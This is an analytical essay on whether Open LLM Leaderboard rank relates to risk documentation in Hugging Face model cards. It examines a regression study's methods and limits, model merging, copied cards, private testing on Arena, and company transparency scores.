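Chakraborti and colleagues then kept only models whose training data was on Hugging Face, because the Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation, two organizations that define open-source software, both consider openness about training data essential to open-source AI. They also needed a verified count of each model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They had parameter counts for 140,783 models and data sizes for 17,260, but both for only 7,093. Removing one outlier left 7,092 models, of which 789 had been on the leaderboard. The abstract gives the total as 7,902, apparently with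 two digits swapped.

| Group | Models | Report an evaluation | Document risks | Report carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable models | 456,545 | 15.9% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Open data and known size | 7,092 | 23.2% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Those on the leaderboard | 789 | 100%, through the leaderboard | 8.7% | 1.5% |

Leaderboard models had risk documentation slightly more often than the open-data group as a whole. This is no evidence that entering the leaderboard discouraged documentation, although the rule requiring a card may have raised their rate.

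### How the regression works

Chakraborti and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It works with odds instead of percentages. If 8.7% of models document risks, the odds are 8.7 to 91.3, or about 0.095. The method assumes that each predictor multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is the same as adding a fixed amount to their logarithm:

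log(odds of documenting risks) = intercept + b₁ × score + b₂ × model size + …

The regression estimates a coefficient b for each predictor while holding the other predictors constant. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of b gives the odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds when that predictor rises by one unit. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship, and 0.5 means the odds halve.

In their first regression, which covered all 7,092 models, Chakraborti and colleagues tested whether authors who report an evaluation also document risks. The coefficient was 0.913, which gives an odds ratio of 2.49, so the odds of documenting risks were 149% higher when an evaluation was reported. The paper describes such models as 149.2% "more likely" to document risks, which slightly overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. For example, if the probability of documenting risks were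 6% without a reported evaluation, it would be about 14% with one, not 15%.

This could mean that testing makes risks easier to write up, as in the two-developer example with complementary tasks, or that thorough authors do both. Reporting carbon emissions was an even stronger predictor, with an odds ratio of 8.8. Estimating emissions doesn't help find biases or misuse, so a general habit of careful documentation probably explains much of the link.

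### Higher scores and thinner cards

The second regression covered the 789 leaderboard models. All of them had been tested, so Chakraborti and colleagues used each model's average score across the leaderboard's six tests instead of whether it had been evaluated. If a model appeared more than once, they used its best result. They also controlled for the number of submissions, the numerical precision of the tested version, and whether users had flagged the model, for example because its developer seemed to have trained it on the test questions.

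The coefficient for score was −0.763 per standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.001, below the threshold of 0.01 that Chakraborti and colleagues had set. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.47, so a model that scored one standard deviation higher but was otherwise the same had 53% lower odds of having its risks documented.

To see what this means in percentages, suppose that a model with an average score has the sample's overall 8.7% chance of documenting risks:

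one standard deviation higher: 0.095 × 0.47 = 0.044, or a chance of about 4%

one standard deviation lower: 0.095 / 0.47 = 0.20, or a chance of about 17%

These are illustrations, not counts of actual cards. A model's real chance also depends on its other characteristics, some of which matter more than its score.

The direction of the relationship is clearer than its size. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.23 for the coefficient, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.74 for the odds ratio. The higher-scoring model would have a chance of having risk documentation of just under 3% at the lower end of that interval and between 6% and 7%, not far from the average, at the upper end.

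### Size, teams and companies

Several other predictors passed the threshold of 0.01. The table also includes the number of submissions, which did not pass it. In the first six rows, the odds ratio is for a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor, mostly on a logarithmic scale.

| Predictor | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| Number of parameters | 1.95 | 0.0008 |
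| Members of the developer's team | 2.88 | below 0.0001 |
| Commits (saved changes) to the repository | 2.24 | below 0.0001 |
| Total models by the same developer | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| Submissions of the model | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| Developer is a company | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Card reports carbon emissions | 10.7 | 0.001 |

Larger teams and projects with more commits documented risks more often, while developers with many models did so less often. This fits the idea that documentation takes time and that developers with many releases have less time for each one. The first regression shows the same patterns for commits and total models, but their signs are reversed in its table because Chakraborti and colleagues inverted those two variables to fit the data better. A negative coefficient for commits therefore means that more commits went with more documentation.

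The result for companies is harder to interpret. Their odds of documenting risks were 81% lower than those of other developers when team size, model size and the other factors in the analysis were equal. But companies usually have more people than a hobbyist working alone, and a larger team raises the odds. By these estimates, a team about 1.6 standard deviations larger would offset this difference. In the earlier version of the study, which also compared raw percentages for all usable models, companies documented risks more often than average.

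A similar problem affects the main result. Because the regression holds size constant, a high scorer here is a model that scores well for its size. Large models usually score higher, and larger models had higher odds of documenting risks. For a model one standard deviation above average in both score and size, the two effects nearly cancel out:

0.47 × 1.95 = 0.91

So the models at the very top of the table, many of which were large, may have documented risks about as often as those in the middle. Whether to adjust for size depends on whom developers see as their rivals. A company with a 70-billion-parameter model probably cared about the overall ranking. The developer who remembered having the best model built on Mistral 7B was competing against models of the same size, so the adjusted comparison is better for developers like that.

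In the first regression, risk documentation was more common among models with more likes from users, a measure of popularity rather than score. Among the leaderboard models, likes had no clear relationship with documentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards, but the sample was small and the definition broad.

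### How reliable the estimate is

Only about 69 of the 789 models (8.7%) had risk documentation. The regression has 24 predictors, which leaves about three documented models per predictor, while a common but crude rule of thumb is ten. Logistic regression tends to exaggerate effects when the rarer outcome has so few cases, so the true odds ratio could well be closer to 1 than the estimate of 0.47 is.

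The shortage is visible in the results. Four predictors have coefficients with absolute values between 15 and 18, and p-values near 0.99. The coefficient for models tested at 4-bit precision is −18, which would make their odds of documenting risks over 60 million times lower. Estimates like this usually appear when every model in a category has the same outcome, for example if none of the 4-bit models documents risks. The software then keeps pushing the coefficient towards infinity. This doesn't necessarily distort the estimate for score, but the models in those categories add almost nothing to it, so the useful sample is smaller than 789.

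Chakraborti and colleagues checked their results by removing predictors that overlapped too much with others, testing the pattern of the errors, and fitting a simpler version without the more complicated transformations. The main result held up, but these checks can't make up for having only 69 documented models.

They also can't show whether those 69 are independent of one another, which the standard calculation assumes. Chakraborti and colleagues combined repeated submissions of the same model, but they report no adjustment for different models by the same developer. Models often share a developer. In Liang and colleagues' 2022 data, 32,111 cards came from 6,392 accounts, an average of five each. Hugging Face noted that leaderboard users sometimes submitted many variants at once. Chae and colleagues used a computer to group popular models by the wording of their cards, and several groups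 corresponded to particular developers.

If one developer pastes the same risk section into six cards, those cards provide little more evidence than one. Controlling for how many models a developer has made doesn't solve this. If similarities between a developer's cards double the variance of the estimate, the 95% interval for the odds ratio widens to between 0.24 and 0.89, and the p-value rises to about 0.02, above the 0.01 threshold. If the variance triples, the interval includes 1. The published table doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, but anyone with the original data could quickly check by recalculating the standard errors with models grouped by developer.

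The sample may also be unrepresentative. The 789 models are 11% of the 7,173 that completed all six tests. Requiring open training data probably excluded many of the strongest company models, because companies often keep that data secret. It may also have let in some models that were only partly open. A hobbyist who trained Meta's Llama a little further on a public set of conversations could list that set, even though Meta hasn't released the data behind Llama. If the excluded companies and hobbyists behave differently from those in the sample, the leaderboard as a whole could show a weaker relationship, or none.

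### What counts as documentation

Chakraborti and colleagues recorded only whether a card had substantive risk text, and they acknowledge that they didn't assess whether the text was adequate for the model. This is a serious limitation for a study of effort, since a developer who writes one vague sentence counts the same as one who spends a month testing for bias. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards by how completely they covered each subject. The cards often mentioned limitations, bias and safety evaluation, but rarely described them in depth.

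High scorers could therefore have fewer risk sections but better ones, or the reverse. Some developers may also have written about risks elsewhere, such as in a separate paper, which the scanning program would probably miss because it checks the card itself. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* found references to a paper for 13.5% of models. If developers of high-scoring models publish papers more often, some of the difference could come from where they describe risks. Other developers may have relied on the card of the model they started from, as those who adapt or merge existing models commonly do.

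### Why a high score is not a lead

Suppose three models score 74.1, 74.0 and 60. In a tournament, the first is the leader and the second is a laggard in a very close race. Because their scores are so close, the regression predicts nearly the same documentation for both. It contrasts them with the third model, which is too far behind to compete with either. The study therefore compares strong models with weak ones, while tournament theory is mostly about rivals and the gap between them.

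The regression also assumes that each standard deviation of score has the same effect on the odds, from the bottom of the leaderboard to the top. In the two-developer example, documentation was lowest in a close race and higher when one developer was far ahead, so plotting it against the gap would give a U-shape. A single slope can't show a U, and it would be negative if most models in the sample were on the left side, even if clear leaders wrote the fullest cards. Chakraborti and colleagues tested for some kinds of curvature and kept the score term linear, but a test with 69 documented models could easily miss an upturn among the few models at the top.

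The study also can't show what rank a model had when its developer wrote the card. Chakraborti and colleagues collected the cards in June 2024, while the scores dated from any time in the previous 13 months. They controlled for the age of each repository, which helps if documentation habits changed over time but doesn't solve this problem. A developer might have written the risk section a month before getting a score, or added it after months at the top, and the data would look the same.

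Some developers may never have seen their score. In *Request for Enhanced Model Submission Tracking on HuggingFaceH4/open_llm_leaderboard*, a user who had submitted three models could find only one on the list of requests and asked for notifications. A maintainer replied that the leaderboard didn't store who submitted which model and that people could submit without an account. The user later searched the request files and found that two of the models had failed. If a user had this much trouble tracking their own models, a developer whose model was submitted by a stranger could easily have been unaware of the submission.

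Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that repeated entries can be a sign of competitiveness. If competitive developers had less time for their cards, models with more submissions should have less risk documentation. Instead, the estimated odds of risk documentation were higher for models with more submissions, with an odds ratio of 1.37. This isn't strong evidence against the idea, because the result missed the threshold of 0.01 and many submissions could also mean that a model was popular or that somebody wanted to see how it performed at different precisions.

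The explanations that don't require developers to know their rank therefore fit the negative link between score and documentation at least as well as those that do require it.

In the 2024 version of the study, Chakraborti and colleagues wrote that they were exploring a correlation, not establishing a cause. They had also considered two other popular leaderboards (the vote-based Chatbot Arena and one for models that turn text into numbers for search) but found too few fully open projects on either. The published article omits both points and concludes that a narrow focus on performance "can undermine developer accountability". The regression doesn't establish this, though it may well be true.

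### A better test of what leaders do

A better study would follow the same developers over time. To find out whether being ahead affects Ana's fault reports, we would compare her reports from before and after Ben overtakes her. Comparing her with Ben at the end of the year would mostly show which of them is more conscientious.

Most of the data for such a study already exists. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which records the date and content of every change. *On the Creation of Representative Samples of Software Repositories* (2024) describes HFCommunity, a periodically released database of these histories. In *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository*, Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2024) combined it with other Hugging Face data to assemble development histories and card text for over 380,000 models. Hugging Face's archive still holds the results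 and submission requests from the leaderboard's first edition, so researchers should be able to reconstruct the ranking on most dates.

They could then identify every model that lost the lead in the table or its size category, and compare changes to its risk section in the weeks before and after. Leaders that kept their place during the same weeks would serve as a control group, in case everyone was updating cards at the time. People unaware of the scores should judge the risk text for depth and accuracy, so that a pasted disclaimer doesn't count as much as a real assessment.

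A shortage of edits could be the main obstacle. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 language-model repositories and found changes to documentation files in 25.8% of them, with an average of four changes each. At the same rates, about 1,850 of the 7,173 models on the leaderboard would have documentation edits, for a total of about 7,400. Most of these edits would probably correct a typo or add a test score. The paper also found that many developers publish a new version in a new repository instead of updating the old one. Researchers should therefore also check whether a developer's next model has a fuller or thinner risk section than the last, and what rank the developer held when it published each one.

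Comparing models by the same developer removes the effect of lasting differences between developers, such as staff numbers or concern about ethics. But only developers who document some models and not others provide any information, just as only participants who divided their effort contributed much to the puzzle experiment. With 69 documented models, there might be very few such developers.

The second edition gives better evidence of what developers knew, because Hugging Face stored the username of whoever submitted each model. Researchers could therefore limit the study to developers who entered their own work and presumably looked up the result. The second edition also provides a natural experiment, because Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 of its models. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains that the company's software had been marking some mathematics answers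 incorrectly. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

The rescoring changed ranks without any change in the models or their developers' effort. This makes it a cleaner test than losing the lead to a rival, because a developer who is overtaken may already have stopped working on the model. If rank affects documentation, developers whose models rose should have begun to treat their cards differently from developers whose models fell. But the rescoring was announced on 14 February 2025, and burtenshaw declared the leaderboard retired four weeks later. Few developers would have revised a risk section in that time, and some may not have noticed their new rank.

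The switch to harder tests in June 2024 left more time for a response. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved as many as 59 places. But the new tests measured partly different abilities, so a model's change in rank could reflect how its developer had trained it as well as luck.

Any of these studies should measure the gap to the nearest rival and allow for a U-shaped relationship between that gap and documentation. The simplest way is to compare documentation for clear leaders, models in a close race, and models far behind. Researchers could also estimate one slope for models behind their nearest rival and another for models ahead. Adding the square of the gap to a regression is more common but can mislead, since a relationship that only flattens near the top may look like a U.

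The study would also need enough models. In the earlier illustration, 8.7% of one group and 4.3% of the other document risks. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 490 independent models in each group at the usual 5% significance level, and about 730 at the 1% level that Chakraborti and colleagues used. Splitting their 789 models in half gives fewer than 400 per group. If the true difference is nearer the weak end of their interval, 8.7% against 6.6%, each group would need about 2,500. The first edition's archive has that many models only if researchers drop the requirement for open training data. Similar cards from the same developer would raise the number needed further.

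## How open-source developers differ from the contestants in the theory

Ana and Ben compete for a fixed bonus until the end of December, and neither can draw on the other's sales. Open-source developers compete for a vaguer reward on a leaderboard with no closing date. They can enter many models, and they can often build on a model that ranks above theirs. The last difference probably matters most, because it makes safe leads rare and fills the leaderboard with models whose developers know little about how they were trained.

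These differences affect both of the links that tournament theory can predict between rank and risk documentation. Higher-ranked developers may write less about risks because they put more effort into their scores, or they may write more because a safe lead leaves them time to write the model card.

### What a top place brings

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked why skilled programmers give their work away. Part of their answer was that good public work brings job offers, investors and the respect of other programmers. They expected this motive to be strongest when the relevant audience can see the work, when effort improves it, and when it reveals talent. A leaderboard makes scores visible, but it is less clear how much a score reveals about talent, since it may owe a lot to somebody else's model. A careful risk section is also public work,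 so an employer who reads it could reward it even though it doesn't count toward the ranking.

The value of a top place also depends on how many people choose models by rank. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of peers, and five had barely heard of leaderboards. Several waited weeks or months before trying a newly top-ranked model. The three who worked on language processing were under more pressure because reviewers expected them to compare their work with the best models.

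Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants treated rankings as "weak priors", or rough guides for narrowing a search. This seems inconsistent with the paper's own count, in which five barely knew that rankings existed and only three used a leaderboard as a filter. Eight people recruited through one university and its contacts can't represent everyone who downloads models, but they suggest that a top place impresses other model builders more than it impresses ordinary users.

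A high rank may also count for little without documentation. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) sorted its list of Open LLM Leaderboard models by downloads because so many entries lacked adequate documentation. Hugging Face gave visitors to the second edition of the leaderboard a button that showed only models from providers it trusted, such as EleutherAI and Mistral, which would hide a first-place model from an unknown hobbyist.

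A small or uncertain prize weakens the negative link, because it gives developers less reason to neglect their model cards in order to raise their scores. In the earlier two-developer example, cutting the prize from 6 to 3 raises documentation in a level race from 0.54 units to 0.93. However, some people will work for first place even if it brings them nothing else, as the Oxford students did.

### A contest without an end date

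Unlike the retailers in the sales contests, developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard did not know when their contest would end. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the second edition had stopped taking submissions by 13 March 2025, a day before burtenshaw announced its retirement. Developers therefore could not have planned a final push, or relaxed because too little time remained for a rival to catch up.

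The second edition then held results for 4,576 models, so on average about 120 had arrived each week. With that many newcomers, a leader can expect to lose its place eventually:

average length of a lead in weeks = 1 / (entries per week × chance that each one beats the leader)

If each of 120 weekly entries has a 1 in 120 chance of beating the leader, the lead lasts a week on average. If the leader improves its score enough to halve that chance, the lead lasts two weeks. Halving the chance again extends it to four, so the second improvement adds more time than the first. In the contest with a fixed end, by contrast, extra effort earns less as the gap widens. A leader who values time at the top may therefore never reach the point where it is safe to stop improving, which removes the main reason to expect fuller cards from leaders.

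But people may lose interest in a model before it loses its lead. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examined whether lasting communities form around models on Hugging Face. Of the 1.1 million models studied, only 8.5% had any public comments or proposed edits. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average, including stray comments and bot activity long after most people had left. Users usually moved on to the next release.

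Attention to a model doesn't last long, so late documentation is less useful. In the bank contest, neglect of uncounted loans faded after about two weeks. A developer who took that long to return to the risk section would have missed about a third of the average model's active life, and probably the busiest third. This lowers documentation at every rank, so it doesn't by itself create a link between documentation and rank.

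### Several entries from one developer

A retailer has one sales total, but a developer can enter ten variants of a model and keep the best result. If the variants are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, following a bell curve, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.6 for the best of two. A developer can therefore climb the leaderboard just by entering more variants.

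Hugging Face limited how many models from one account could enter each week, but the limit counted requests made by anyone for that account's models. ehartford, in *I didn't submit 9 models in 7 days*, reported being locked out after making about three requests. In *Queue is currently very slow*, a discussion opened by Walmart-the-bag, another developer could not enter a new model because somebody had submitted 11 of that developer's older ones in a week. Hugging Face's staff had considered accepting entries only from a model's author, but decided against it because some authors were "less interested in getting an accurate evaluation" than the community was. They also admitted that people had found ways around the weekly limit.

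Repeated entry probably strengthens the negative link between leaderboard score and risk documentation. A developer who enters ten variants can paste the same text into all ten model cards, but testing all ten for risks takes ten times the work. Since large batches are more likely to produce a winner, the top of the table will contain many models from prolific developers. Chakraborti and colleagues found that developers with more models documented risks less often. But repeated entry is a poor explanation for their main result, because they held the developer's number of models constant when they compared high and low scorers.

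It could also have the opposite effect. An author might enter ten variants with two-sentence cards, see which one scores highest, and write a full card only for that one. High-scoring models would then have the fuller cards. The dates of card edits could show how often this happens.

### Merging a rival's model

An open-source developer can use the leader's output, as if Ben could start December with a copy of Ana's 40 sales. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one made by further training, compressing or merging another model's weights, or parameters. Borrowing only the design or the code doesn't count.

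The models in a merge usually share a common ancestor. The researchers behind *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) made one merge, supermario_v1, from two models that both descended from Beagle14-7B. They randomly discarded 30% of the changes that each model had made to its ancestor's weights, scaled up the rest to compensate, and combined them. Leaving out the random step, the calculation for each weight is:

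merged weight = ancestor's weight + 0.8 × (change in model A + change in model B)

If a weight is 0.20 in the ancestor, 0.26 in model A and 0.18 in model B, the changes are +0.06 and −0.02, which add up to 0.04. The merged weight is 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232. A computer repeats this for billions of weights without any further training.

Free software makes this easy. *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024) describes a widely used program that can merge models on an ordinary processor with limited memory. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the user may only need to choose how much weight each model gets. It also reports that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are merges. The true share may be higher, because authors labeled their own entries. fblgit complained in *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard* that several models in the top 50 had the wrong label.

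Merged models often score well, but Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns that their scores tend to be higher than their actual performance. A user's post, *Expand the existing or introduce a new "knowledge base" of the leaderboard*, suggests that people simply merged the top-scoring models to get a higher score. If the original models had trained on test questions, the merged model would benefit from that too. The post offers no measurements, but the explanation is plausible.

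The closest evidence on how quickly rivals can catch up by building on a better model comes from the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard, a Korean counterpart to Hugging Face's. *Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study* (Park and Kim, 2024) followed it for eleven months. When the best pretrained model improved, the best instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, improved about a week later. After April 2024 the pretrained models stopped improving, and so did the instruction-tuned ones. These patterns are in group averages and top scores, so they don't prove that each new model was built on the one that had just taken the lead, but they do suggest that other developers soon build on published advances.

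Under the theory, model merging keeps the race near the top close, so leaders lose free time they might have used for their model cards. This weakens the case for a positive link between leaderboard rank and risk documentation.

Model merging weakens the usual explanation for a negative link between leaderboard performance and risk documentation, which is that developers work on their scores at the expense of their model cards (effort substitution). If a merge takes an evening, its author has plenty of time left for the card. A blank risk section on a merged model is therefore poor evidence of effort substitution. The author may not know what to write, having neither chosen the training data nor watched the model learn.

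### Copied and generated cards

Model cards tend to get shorter as developers build on one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter, and more often contained wording typical of automatic generation.

Software can write an acceptable card for a merge because the merge's files already contain the recipe. MergeKit produces a card by default that lists the merged models, the method and the settings. This card is easily long enough to pass a 200-character rule, but it has no section on risks. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to draft a whole card from a model's files or from a related paper. About 54% of its cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had only a few small errors. Like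 RiskRAG, the system doesn't test the model for risks.

A derived model can inherit risks from its parent even when its model card omits the warning about them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attacks designed for one model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than attacks designed for unrelated models. The paper also points out that naming the parent model is voluntary and that nobody checks it. Readers can look up the original warning if the card names the parent, but otherwise the warning is effectively lost.

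Some people who merge models do write about risks. An individual developer maintains OrangeMix, a popular set of merged models for anime pictures. Its card warns that many of the component models used a leaked model, trained on images from sites that people could consider illegal. Choksi and colleagues note that other parts of the card are incomplete. The developer could write this warning just from knowing where the component models came from, without running any tests.

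If many of the top models on a leaderboard are merges that inherit sparse model cards, they strengthen the negative link between high rank and risk documentation even if no developer responds to rank. This could matter a lot on the full Open LLM Leaderboard, but perhaps less in the study by Chakraborti and colleagues, which probably left out many merges. The study included only models that listed training data on Hugging Face, and a merge's card often lists its parent models instead.

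### Missing cards on the Korean leaderboard

The Korean leaderboard shows how bare entries can be when the organizer doesn't reject them. *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined 772 submissions from the leaderboard's first months. One submission could have several problems.

| Problem | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem with the model card | 481 | 62.3% |
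| No model card | 270 | 35.0% |
| Card under 200 characters | 127 | 16.5% |
| No licence | 61 | 7.9% |
| Author deleted the model after submitting it | 41 | 5.3% |
| Merge without significant changes | 5 | 0.6% |

The three specific card problems account for 458 of the 481, and the paper doesn't explain the other 23. Even so, 397 submissions, or 51%, had either no card or one too short to hold more than a couple of sentences, so at least half had essentially no risk documentation. Hugging Face's admission check would have rejected all 397.

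Park and colleagues found that sparse documentation was normal among contestants, but they did not compare model cards with scores, so their figures don't show whether it was more common near the top. If hardly anyone writes a risk section, a leaderboard can't show much of a link between rank and risk documentation, positive or negative.

The share of merges is tiny compared with the 30% reported for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Park and colleagues attribute this to restraint by a community that shared their dislike of flooding the leaderboard with merges. Such a norm could make leads safer by discouraging the quickest way to catch up. But Park and colleagues counted only merges without significant changes, and they used model cards to sort entries into types. If they also relied on cards to identify merges, they could have missed any among the 270 models without cards.

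### What an organizer can change

Hugging Face could decide which models visitors saw, though it couldn't control how much attention the top model received. Developers responded when missing information made their models harder to find. In *Marked deleted/incomplete*, CultriX asked why several models didn't appear in the normal view. Hugging Face's staff replied that the filter for merges hid one and that two had no licence in their cards. CultriX added the licences, and the models appeared. Other leaderboards have similar rules. On one run by Intel, eduardo-alvarez told a developer to update the model's card before the entry could count as valid (*Hello! Thanks for submitting to the leaderboard*). Another leaderboard reuses Hugging Face's check for a card and a licence, as the code in *check validity* shows.

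A similar rule that hides models without risk sections could reverse the negative link between rank and risk documentation. The top model would lose thousands of potential readers if hidden, while the model in 3,000th place would lose almost none, so high scorers would have the strongest reason to comply. The leaderboard would have to hide models after scoring them instead of rejecting them at entry, because an entry requirement applies to all developers before they know their rank.

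The likely result is more risk sections, but not necessarily better ones. A licence takes a minute to add and anybody can check it, but a developer could pass an automatic check for risk text by pasting in a disclaimer. To reward real assessment, the organizer would need people to read the cards, which would be hard with 120 new models a week.

### Volunteers who value openness

Many open-source developers aren't working mainly for a prize. *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf's survey of 684 software developers, found that the strongest motive was enjoyment, in particular how creative people felt while working on a project. Enjoyment could explain why a volunteer keeps tinkering with a model after taking the lead, but it is less likely to lead them to write a risk section, which few people find creative.

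A commitment to openness is a more promising motive, but there are different kinds of openness. Choksi and colleagues distinguish between process openness, which means publishing everything needed to reproduce a model, and use openness, which means letting people use it without restrictions. A developer can care deeply about either and still write nothing about risks. Choksi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 14% of models on a site built around sharing declared their training data and only 18% documented possible biases.

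For developers who do see warnings as part of being open, documentation has a high value, b, whatever their rank. This can produce a negative link on its own. Suppose two developers face the same reward for scoring, m = 1, and the tasks interfere moderately, with k = 0.5. One values documentation at 1 and the other at 1.4. The formulas from the two-developer example give the following results:

| Value of documentation, b | Ranked effort | Documentation |
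|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.4 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The more committed developer writes almost twice as much and will usually score lower. People who cared more about the vaccines also tended to rank lower in the puzzle experiment. If writing documentation doesn't interfere with raising the score, the more committed developer still writes more but doesn't score lower as a result. High scorers may then document more or less, depending on which developers care about openness.

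### A hobbyist in first place for a week

Suppose Mia merges models as a hobby. She downloads two small models that score 74.0 and 73.6 and combines them in six different ways. She submits all six merged models, and MergeKit generates their cards. One parent model's card warns of wrong drug doses, while the other's has only template text in its risk section. Mia's cards list both parents but don't repeat the warning.

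Copying it would take very little time. But she doesn't know whether the warning still applies after the merge, and testing that would take much longer.

On Wednesday one of the six models scores 74.5 and takes first place. Visitors who filter out merges don't see it. Suppose 1,000 people a day still read its card during its week at the top, and 100 a day for the five weeks after that. A warning added on Wednesday would reach 10,500 readers, while one added after Mia loses the lead would reach 3,500.

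If the developer is like the leaders in the puzzle experiment, first place satisfies her pride and she starts working on the model card. But she also sees that other people are downloading her model, and a seventh merge might keep her in first place for another week, so she makes one, and it scores 74.3.

The following Wednesday, a stranger merges Mia's best model with another and scores 74.7. The new card names Mia's model but not that model's parents, so the warning about drug doses is now two steps away. If Mia reacts like the bank outlets that lost a prize position, she will be even less likely to work on her card for the next two weeks.

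A study that compared leaderboard scores with model cards would count both models as high scorers without risk documentation. Mia could have copied the warning in a few minutes on Monday, but the study would make it look as though competition had left the developers no time to write. If she had copied it, the study would have counted her as a high scorer who documents risks, even though her model and its rank would have been the same.

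## Leading and trailing companies and their model cards

Google, OpenAI and their competitors resemble Ana and Ben more closely than most hobbyists do, because they usually know where they rank, release their own models, and can gain customers and investors from a top place. But the model cards of companies near the top show no consistent pattern. Some of these companies have launched a leading model with a late or missing card, while others have published the most detailed cards in the industry. A company's customers seem to affect its documentation more than its rank does, and laws in the European Union and California now require the largest developers to document some risks regardless of rank.

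### Stakes, staff and promises

A company competing for large contracts has a bigger prize to win than a hobbyist, so under effort substitution its documentation should be thinner. But a company can hire people to write the card. At one company in Tang and colleagues' interviews, the ethics team wrote the risk section. If engineers work on the score and other staff write the card, k is close to zero for the writing.

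Both groups still depend on the launch date. Staff can't finish testing a model until engineers finish building it, and every extra week of testing gives a rival another week to launch first. In companies, effort substitution should therefore produce late model cards more often than cards that are never filled in.

Companies also have more to lose than hobbyists by disclosing a risk, although their silence looks more suspicious than a hobbyist's. A lawyer can quote an admission in a model card in court, which might help explain why companies had lower odds of documenting risks in Chakraborti and colleagues' regression.

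Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that Google and other companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the best existing ones. The pledge applied only to leaders, since a company that merely caught up with its rivals could publish nothing without breaking it. Google made broader promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

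### Private testing on Arena

Companies put effort into their rank. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and results for 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

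As on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a developer with several entries has an advantage from luck alone. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same small model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The size of the advantage from entering many versions is less clear. The gain is about 100 points for 10 versions in the paper's summary of its simulation, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the detailed description. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinions.

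Private testing may help explain why the lead changed hands so quickly. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model retook first place the next day. Neither company had a safe lead, so it makes sense that they did not ease off as the retailers with safe leads did.

This doesn't show that competing took time away from model cards, because companies often have several candidate versions at the end of development, and entering them all takes little extra work. Training a model specifically for Arena takes more work. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test that closely tracks Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

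### Transparency scores and leaderboard standing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of companies. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what each had disclosed, mostly about its main model as of May 2025. Five questions covered risks: whether the company had named the risks it considered, published its own test results by the release date, given enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and identified outside testers (two questions).

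| Share of the five risk questions satisfied | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM |
| 60% | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 40% | Amazon, Writer |
| 20% | DeepSeek, Google, Meta |
| 0% | Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |

Singh and colleagues name three companies that reached first place on Arena between November 2024 and March 2025: Google, OpenAI and xAI. They satisfied an average of 27% of the risk questions, compared with 38% for the other nine companies that make language models. The gap resembles the negative link on Hugging Face, but it depends heavily on IBM. Without IBM, the others average 30%. Three companies picked at random from the twelve would do at least as badly as the leaders about 40% of the time.

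Companies with similar standing also behaved very differently. Wan and colleagues chose Anthropic and xAI because both were at the technical frontier, but Anthropic satisfied three of the five questions and xAI satisfied none.

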